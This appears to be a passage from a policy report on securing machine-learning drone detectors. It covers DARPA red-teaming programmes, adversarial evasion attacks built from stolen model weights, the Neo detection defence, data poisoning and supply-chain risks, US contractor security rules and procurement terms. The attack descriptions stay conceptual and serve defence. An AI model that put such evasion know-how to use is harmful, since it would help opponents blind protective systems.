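GARD wound down in the 2024 fiscal year, for which the Pentagon had requested $10 million in programme funding. By then DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the programme's defences "state-of-the-art", but DARPA did not claim that any fielded system was safe from deception.

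The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests military systems instead of looking for general defences. DARPA's page *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team will attack autonomous ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could field within one to three years.

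DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out SABER, a 24-month programme of repeated exercises that let the red team improve its methods between tests. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, described its stages in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Four months of planning are followed by nine months with four exercises on unmanned ground vehicles. The team then repeats the exercises with drones and writes up its methods.

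Bastian thinks earlier work focused too much on the model, because an enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. The programme's rules accordingly treat tampering with the software environment in which a model runs as a valid attack, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The programme covers models that classify or detect things, not language models.

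DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026 (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The company will develop physical attacks, such as objects or patterns placed in the real world, and take part in field tests. A search found no published SABER results. If Bastian's schedule runs from Kitware's announcement, the drone exercises would start around June 2027.

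Even then, SABER may not answer the question for drone detectors. The programme covers autonomous vehicles, which would include an interceptor drone that recognises its target by camera but not a microphone network or a radar at an airbase. SABER's methods could still be useful for testing those systems.

### Replacing the stolen model

A new model trained from scratch on the same recordings will share hardly any weights with the stolen one, but it may still fail on the same inputs because it will have learned similar features. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, attacks calculated from a leaked image classifier succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time against that classifier and 86.6 per cent of the time against its replacement, even though the replacement's training data included extra pictures meant to make it different.

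Retraining on new recordings helps more. In Gazit and colleagues' simulation, attacks built with a surrogate that had the target's architecture but separate training recordings were only about half as effective as attacks built with the target's own weights. A stolen model would be much like that surrogate once its replacement had been trained on new recordings, so retraining this way might restore about half of what was lost in the theft. Recordings more varied than those in the simulation might restore more.

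A developer should therefore change as much as it can. It can collect recordings from new places and seasons, start from a different pretrained network, or change the preprocessing code so that the model receives a different kind of picture. New recordings matter most where the old model was weak. If the old model missed drones in front of trees, a new one trained on the same few pictures of trees will probably miss them too.

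The developer still has a copy of the stolen model, so it can calculate attacks from the old weights, run them against the replacement, and hold back any version that fails. Passing would not prove the new model safe, since the thief may find an attack the developer did not try.

Shan and colleagues' own system, Neo, uses the stolen model as a detector of attacks. It works as follows.

1. The developer trains the replacement on the original data plus extra computer-generated pictures, a different set for each type of object. This slightly shifts how the model responds to unusual inputs.
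2. The replacement runs alongside the stolen model, and both score every input.
3. The system compares how strongly the two models support the replacement's answer.
4. If the stolen model is much more certain than the replacement, the system flags the input as a probable attack.

The comparison works because an attacker tunes his input to the stolen model and fits it too closely. The system computes

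d = ln(p_old) − ln(p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. In an invented case, an attacked picture of a drone gets "bird" with 99.9 per cent from the stolen model and 40 per cent from the replacement, so d is about 0.92. An ordinary picture of a bird gets about 95 per cent from both, so d is close to zero.

After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3 per cent of attacks when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary inputs, and at least 98.9 per cent when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent. The replacement models were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker with several stolen models can look for inputs that fit none of them too closely, and after seven thefts the filter caught 81 per cent of attacks on the task with ten types of object. The system withstood about 7 to 10 thefts, compared with fewer than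 two for the groups of differing models.

The researchers also tried seven adaptive attacks, assuming that the attacker knew how the system worked and had a tenth of the original training data. Most reduced the number of thefts the system could withstand by less than one. The most effective attackers made their own variants of the stolen models, which in one case reduced the number from 7.1 to 5.4. Attackers who made their inputs fit the stolen model less closely sometimes got past the filter, but these weaker attacks often failed to fool the replacement model.

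Nobody has published a test of this system on a drone detector. Shan and colleagues assume that the full training data is safely offline, but a thief in a contractor's network may take it along with the weights. Flagging 5 per cent of ordinary inputs would also be too much for many sites. At the invented airbase with 3,500 bird tracks a week, it would add 175 flags to the 35 false alarms. The filter would also miss an opponent who flies where the old model was weak, because his recordings would be ordinary inputs for both models. Running the extra models also slows detection. After seven thefts, one classification took 35 milliseconds instead of 5.

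### How fast soldiers can get a new model

The best public evidence on how quickly detectors can be updated comes from ANVIL, the British system that helps reconnaissance drones find targets. Its equipment lets a unit add new targets and adapt to changed conditions within 24 hours. Dstl describes ANVIL as the first case in which soldiers led the development of computer vision models. Three Army units are receiving the equipment.

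This shows that retraining need not take months, but not that a counter-drone developer could recover from a theft in a day. Dstl gives no accuracy figures for the adapted models. Adapting a model to detect a new type of vehicle is also easier than producing one that must differ from its predecessor and still detect every drone. Testing alone could take longer than a day, because a meaningful test needs dozens of flights. Retraining in the units would also put training data and editable models in more places where an opponent could steal them.

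An invented example shows how much each delay matters. An army has 300 units with the same detector. The developer discovers a theft after 60 days and takes 14 days to retrain and test a replacement. The army then updates 210 units in 10 days and the other 90, which are hard to reach, in 45 days. The example counts exposure in unit-days, where one unit-day is one unit using the stolen model for one day, and assumes that each unit gets its update at the end of its group's period.

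- Before discovery: 300 × 60 = 18,000
- Retraining and testing: 300 × 14 = 4,200
- Updating the first group: 210 × 10 = 2,100
- Updating the other units: 90 × 45 = 4,050
- Total: 28,350 unit-days

| Improvement | Unit-days left | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the theft after 30 days instead of 60 | 19,350 | 9,000 |
| Update all units instantly | 22,200 | 6,150 |
| Retrain and test in 1 day instead of 14 | 24,450 | 3,900 |

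Halving the time to discovery prevents more exposure than instant updating would, because every unit is exposed until the developer knows about the theft. This is a reason to spend on logs, decoy files and arrangements for others to warn the developer rather than on faster delivery of updates. A developer could also keep a tested replacement model ready, which would prevent up to 4,200 unit-days of exposure. It would have to store the replacement offline, away from the model in use, or a thief might take both.

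Many thefts may never be discovered, in which case only routine updates end the exposure. A developer that releases a new model every 90 days would, on average, have one ready 45 days after a theft, compared with 74 days in the example, even if it didn't know about the theft. But an update only ends the exposure if the new model resists attacks built on the old one. If half of those attacks still worked, and each day of use therefore counted as half a day, 300 units would accumulate another 27,000 unit-days of exposure in 180 days, nearly as many as in the whole example.

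The ranking also changes if some units face far more drones than others. Suppose the 90 hard-to-reach units are at the front and each meet 50 drones a day, while the other 210 each meet one a week. Discovering the theft 30 days earlier would then spare the front-line units 135,000 drone encounters while still using the stolen model. Updating them instantly would spare them 202,500, because each waits 45 days for its update. Such an army would gain more from delivering updates to the front quickly than from detecting thefts sooner.

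## Procurement rules and contract terms for learned drone detection

How soon an army gets a new detector after a theft depends partly on what the developer has promised. Unless a contract or law requires it, the developer may not have to report that someone copied the weights, retrain the model, or let the army test the replacement. American law requires many defence contractors to protect certain unclassified information and report break-ins. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write AI security rules that explicitly cover model weights, but as of December 2026 none appears to have reached contracts.

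### Certification of contractors

The Pentagon checks contractors' security through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026) explains that Level 1 applies to companies with federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government provides or a company generates for it under a contract. Level 2 applies to controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret. Companies at this level must follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of security controls from the US standards agency. Level 3 applies to certain CUI and involves government assessors. These levels are unrelated to RAND's five levels for protecting weights.

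The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme in phases. In Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, contractors assess their own security. Phase 2 would have brought in independent assessors for Level 2 a year later, and Level 3 would have followed in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and everything after it. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers were to remove outside assessments from their requirements. The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

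Suppliers therefore assess themselves for now, but their duty to protect the information remains. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), a standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, still requires a company to secure the systems that hold covered defence information, report cyber incidents, preserve images (exact copies) of affected systems, and pass these duties on to certain subcontractors. The company has 72 hours to report an incident, according to *CMMC Updates* from NCMBC, a North Carolina centre that advises military suppliers. The images could be especially useful after the theft of a small detector. A 40-megabyte transfer is easy to miss in network records, so investigators may have to work out from the machine which versions of the model the intruder opened.

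The Pentagon gave cost as its reason for the pause. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the November hearing that preparing for a Level 2 assessment, paying the assessor and fixing any faults would cost just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reported that other small suppliers complained of long waits for assessors and were reconsidering defence work. A start-up that makes drone detectors could also have to decide whether to stay in defence work.

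The Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC assessors, told the Pentagon that nothing can replace independent verification and that self-assessment had already failed. It has an interest in audits, but a settlement supports its argument. In November 2026 ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace settled allegations that they had claimed payments between 2018 and 2024 while knowing they did not meet security requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists missing security plans, unapproved cloud storage and inaccurate assessments among the allegations, but no specific break-in. If the allegations were true, self-assessment hid the problems for years. The $13 million payment also gives other companies a reason to assess themselves honestly.

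Integrators can still require an independent certificate from their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments. Only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, said they were relaxing the requirement for subcontractors, and another 39.5 per cent were undecided.

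A company can pass a CMMC assessment and still deliver a detector that someone has tampered with. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* notes that traditional cybersecurity assessments often overlook risks specific to AI. It cites more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Similar ones were still appearing a year later. A developer that protects its drawings correctly could still build its detector on one of these models.

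### What Congress ordered for military AI

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, then change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow the framework (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The section's definition of AI includes source code, "numerical parameters (including model weights)", development data, and software for evaluating the system. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft.

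It is less clear how strictly the framework would treat a drone detector. The Pentagon must give priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems that may interest hackers most, which suggests large general-purpose models. But it must also make security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. A radar classifier with 169,000 weights is hardly a highly capable system, but losing it could expose every site that uses it. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and military command. Few small companies could afford that level of protection. The Pentagon also has to weigh the added security against the slowdown in AI development.

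Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. The Pentagon only had to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026. The law firm adds that CMMC also began with a provision in a defence act, for fiscal 2020, and took years to take effect. At the same pace, AI security rules would reach contracts in late 2031. They might come sooner because the framework is supposed to extend existing schemes such as CMMC, but CMMC's suspension makes that harder.

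Section 1512 applies to the Pentagon's own practices and sets deadlines. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Pentagon had 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy that addresses model extraction, tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files. It also owed Congress a report on gaps in its current security by 31 August 2026. A news search found neither, but the Pentagon may have completed both, since the section requires it to send the report only to two congressional committees.

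Section 1533 of the NDAA creates a team to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, which lobbied for section 1513. In a commentary on the act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count this framework among its most notable AI provisions. If the team made resistance to evasion one of the criteria, every office that buys drone detectors could use the same test.

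Congress is also considering a duty to report stolen weights. In September 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, which would require AI suppliers to report known or suspected theft, sabotage or manipulation of their models (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). Suppliers would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of an incident that posed an acute risk to national security. Another Senate bill, S. 4656 (text on GovInfo), also counts the theft of weights as an incident but applies only to suppliers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

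S. 5601 would not cover most detector makers. It would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. A detector maker with large contracts might qualify if it started from a pretrained network released by a technology giant, though the sponsors probably did not intend this. The bill is about commercial frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

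The annual defence authorisation act would be an obvious way to pass either proposal. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House had passed the fiscal 2027 bill by mid-November but the Senate had not taken it up. The bill expires if Congress does not finish it by 3 January 2027, and the new Congress would then have to start again.

### Exports and European rules

American arms-export rules, known as ITAR, treat software directly related to a listed military item as controlled technical data. Weights are numbers rather than a program, but the detector can't run without them, so a cautious supplier would assume that the weights of a detector built for a listed system need the same export permission as its code. This is an inference from the definition, and a supplier in doubt can ask the State Department which rules apply. Export controls do little to stop theft. They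 matter more for a developer that wants to send weights to a foreign cloud server or a labelling firm abroad.

The Pentagon has been making counter-drone equipment easier to export. The Army now obtains technology-transfer approvals and disclosure clearances in advance for standard versions, so that allies can order them in days instead of months. The page carrying Soldier Systems' *JIATF-401 Leads a New Era in Counter-SUAS Defense* (2026) also lists 29 foreign partners in the Army's online marketplaces for drones and counter-drone systems. Each additional buyer is another place where a copy of the model could be lost. If 29 armies instead of ten shared the detector in the earlier example, the yearly chance of at least one loss would rise from 40 to 77 per cent.

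The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems made or used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells its military detector to an airport may have to comply with the Act for the civilian version, and an army could then ask for the documentation the company had prepared. Britain's defence ministry puts cybersecurity conditions into its contracts and expects suppliers to pass them on to subcontractors. These conditions mainly protect a company's computers and the ministry's information, much as CMMC does.

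### A start-up between the rules

Suppose a 12-person American start-up builds an acoustic drone detector. Before it has any government contract, it downloads an open-source library and a pretrained network, and trains the network on its own recordings of commercial drones. An integrator licenses the detector and builds it into a system for the Army. Later the Army supplies recordings from the front, marked as CUI, to improve the model. The table shows how the rules would probably apply, inferred from their wording. A lawyer might read some of them differently.

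| What the start-up holds | Current rules on contractors' security | Section 1513, once it becomes a contract rule |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recordings of commercial drones | Probably do not apply | Applies, as data used in development |
| Weights trained only on those recordings | Probably do not apply | Applies by name |
| The Army's recordings | Apply | Applies |
| Weights trained further on the Army's recordings | Depends on the marking | Applies by name |
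| The open-source library | Do not apply to its maintainers | Reaches it only through the start-up's duties |

The main gap is in the second row. The government neither provided the original weights nor paid for them, so the current rules may not require the start-up to protect them or report their theft. The Army could settle the case in the fourth row by stating in writing that a model trained on CUI counts as CUI. Officials acknowledge that their marking has been inconsistent, and contractors have asked for standard guidance on common types of data, as DefenseScoop reported in September 2026. It would make sense for that guidance to cover model weights.

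Marking too much would also do harm. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining company, told the November hearing that excessive marking makes it hard to use specialised subcontractors, who need the technical details but can't afford the security. A detector developer would have the same problem using a small firm to label recordings.

Even section 1513 may not apply to the start-up. Its duties apply to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon, and the start-up's contract is with the integrator. The Pentagon would have to require integrators to pass the duties down to their subcontractors, as it already does with the clause on cyber incidents.

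### Terms a buyer can write into the contract

A buyer can write the missing duties into its own contracts without waiting for the law. It could borrow from a clause for language models that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, put into effect on 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause covers notice of incidents and model changes, duties for subcontractors, and end-of-contract planning. A contractor may have to meet these requirements even if another company controls the underlying model, which would be the case for many detector makers if they started from a public network. The agency's first draft, from March 2026, applied to any contract "for AI capabilities". According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency narrowed it to language models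 after industry objected.

For a drone detector, the duty to report a breach should cover the weights, training data, preprocessing code and signing keys, whether or not they have a government marking. Subcontractors should also report directly to the buyer. If a labelling firm, the developer and the integrator each take 72 hours to pass a report up the chain, it reaches the army after nine days. With 300 units in the field, that is 2,700 unit-days of using a stolen model. Direct notice from the labelling firm would cut that by 1,800.

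Subcontractors could also store less information worth stealing. Lattie and another contractor, Dave Dimlich, proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive information without building systems to store it. These workspaces would suit labelling drone recordings better than machining, because machine shops still need printed drawings.

Software buyers often ask for a list of components, and a detector needs a similar list for its data and pretrained networks, including who made and labelled the recordings. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular library for training networks. Some computers installed it in place of the real component, and it sent out user names and files, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. An army with such lists could check within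 hours which of its detectors came from exposed computers. It would have to guard the lists, because an attacker could also use them to choose which component to target.

Pentagon guidance on language models already allows purchasing officials to ask suppliers for similar information about how they trained and evaluated their models, depending on the risk. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the guidance, which is meant to keep language models truthful and politically neutral. For a drone detector, answers to the same questions would show which drone types, seasons and backgrounds were missing from the training data.

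Some tests, such as searching for hidden triggers, require access to the weights. Government testers could run these tests on the developer's machines, so the army gets the results without creating another copy of the weights to protect. The contract should also let testers use recordings the developer has never seen.

Updates need a separate contract term because each one can change the model that the army tested. Repeating the 59 test flights for every quarterly release would take 236 flights a year. It would be cheaper to run every release on the same secret set of recordings and fly only after large changes. The army should decide when an update goes to its units and keep the previous version in case the new one fails. When a new type of drone appears, the army may reasonably accept an update with less testing.

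While the developer is still competing for the contract, the buyer should agree with it on a price and deadline for retraining the model after a theft. The contract also has to define successful retraining. Otherwise, the developer could retrain the model on the same recordings and declare the job done, even though most attacks on the old model might still work, as Shan and colleagues found with image classifiers. The contract should require the new model to find at least as many drones as the old one and to withstand attacks calculated from the stolen weights.

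### Lock-in

A buyer that can neither inspect nor retrain its detector depends on the supplier for as long as it uses the equipment. When a new drone appears, the buyer has to wait for the supplier to update the detector and pay the price it sets. A competitor would have to start almost from scratch, because the supplier holds the labelled recordings. If the detector also sends field recordings back to the supplier, this advantage grows with use. Janssens and Middeldorp's hypothetical army, whose supplier refused to disclose the research design behind its radar model, would depend on its supplier in this way.

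Under the usual American defence contract terms, the government gets broad rights to software whose development it paid for and much narrower rights to software that a company developed with its own money. For commercial products, it generally gets the same licence as other customers. A drone detector can combine all three, such as a commercial base model, the company's own recordings, and retraining that the army paid for. Unless the contract names the weights and each set of recordings, the government and the company may later disagree about who can use them.

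A demand for full rights to a contractor's model is likely to fail. The General Services Administration's first draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The revised draft dropped this licence and protected trade secrets and data that the contractor had before the contract. A buyer of drone detectors could ask for less than ownership, such as the right to have another company retrain the model. It should also keep the labelled recordings from its own sensors, which a Ukrainian developer considered more important than the model.

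In an invented example, the original developer charges an army $400,000 each time it retrains the model. For $3 million upfront, the army could instead buy the labelled recordings and the right to have another company retrain the model for $100,000 a time. The army would break even after ten rounds of retraining. That would take two and a half years with quarterly retraining, but ten years with yearly retraining, by which time the detector would probably be obsolete. The right to retrain is therefore most valuable at the front, where drones change quickly. It also adds a security risk, because the model could be stolen from the second company too.

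The American counter-drone task force hopes to avoid depending on single suppliers by using common standards for connecting equipment. Colonel Tony Lindh, its head of rapid acquisition, told the Army acquisition outlet Behind the Frontlines that shared data formats and a common user interface let units combine sensors and weapons from different makers. These standards make it easier to replace a whole sensor, but they do not help an army that wants to keep the sensor and replace only the model inside, because the maker still controls what runs on the device.

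A buyer can also prepare for the supplier's failure by having a third party hold a copy of the weights, training data and code, and release it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops sending updates. The third party must protect the files as well as the developer does. The buyer should test the copy at least once by retraining a model from it, because something essential may be missing.

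### The marketplace and its test standards

The task force's online marketplace is meant to cut the time it takes to buy counter-drone systems. Authorised buyers from the US armed forces, other agencies and allied countries can order equipment that the task force describes as tested. Lindh says the task force uses special purchasing powers to "bypass traditional timelines". The Army's command for southern Europe and Africa plans to test counter-drone equipment in Morocco in spring 2027, under a programme that aims to deliver new drone technology to soldiers within 180 days.

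Public accounts of the task force's common testing standards give few details, and neither Lindh nor ExecutiveGov mentions tests against deliberate evasion or checks on how suppliers protect their models. The standards may cover both, and the task force would have reason not to publish its evasion tests. Until it describes at least the categories of test, a buyer should not assume that a product in the marketplace has passed such tests.

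Ordinary test flights do not show whether a detector can resist evasion, because it can find every drone in a trial and still miss one with a disturbance designed against its weights. A basic evasion test could start with recordings. Testers would calculate one set of attacks from the detector's weights and another from surrogate models, then report the missed detection rate for each. The difference would give the buyer a rough idea of how much stealing the weights would help an attacker. Flights with the most successful attacks would then show which ones work outside the laboratory.

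Lindh also says that the task force now combines several layers instead of seeking near-perfect defence from a single system. A weakness in one detector therefore matters less if the layers fail independently. But the task force also wants over-the-air software updates and one user interface for all sites. Both would help it deliver a replacement model quickly, but they would also give an intruder a way to reach many sites at once.

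### Buying fast or checking first

The case for buying fast is strongest where soldiers already face drones every day. Suppose a front-line position meets 50 drones a day and has no detector. A new detector would find 80 per cent of them, and skipping a security audit of its maker would deliver it 180 days sooner. In that time it would find 7,200 drones. Now suppose an opponent steals the model and uses it at once, which halves the share of drones found for 74 days until the army replaces the detector. The detector would then miss 1,480 drones it would otherwise have found, so the faster purchase would find more drones overall, even if the theft were certain.

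The faster purchase has a smaller advantage if the position already has a detector that finds 60 per cent of drones. A new detector that arrives 180 days sooner then adds 1,800 detections, only slightly more than would be lost through the theft. If the theft went unnoticed for another month, the slower purchase would be better, provided the audit would have prevented the theft. Audits prevent only some thefts, and many suppliers would lose no model without one, so the faster purchase is still better more often than it would be if every audit prevented a theft.

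Counting drones is misleading for a base far from the front. If one drone passes each week, the same 180 days would add only about 21 detections, most of them probably of harmless hobby drones. An opponent who had the model could save it for a single planned attack on aircraft or a headquarters. A corrupted update could also disable the detectors at many bases on the day of the attack. For such sites, checking the supplier, its software and its update server is worth a delay of a few months.

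A rule that drives out small suppliers can also weaken security, because it leaves the army with fewer kinds of detector, so one stolen model exposes more of its sites. The Pentagon also raised concerns about competition when it paused the audits, though it was worried about production rather than variety among detectors. But a company that cannot afford basic protection for its weights may be a poor supplier even if its detector is good. The government could pay for the security of a few small firms whose models matter most. At Lattie's price of just under $200,000, assessments for ten of them would cost about $2 million, less than 0.05 per cent of the ceiling of the Domestic Shield contracts.

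The Pentagon could order a few units quickly for trials, then require breach notice, testing access and a duty to retrain before it places larger orders. Domestic Shield leaves room for this, because officials had committed only about 1.2 per cent of the contracts' ceiling when they announced them. Suppliers have a strong reason to accept such terms while they are still hoping for most of the money, and they will have less reason once the army depends on their equipment.
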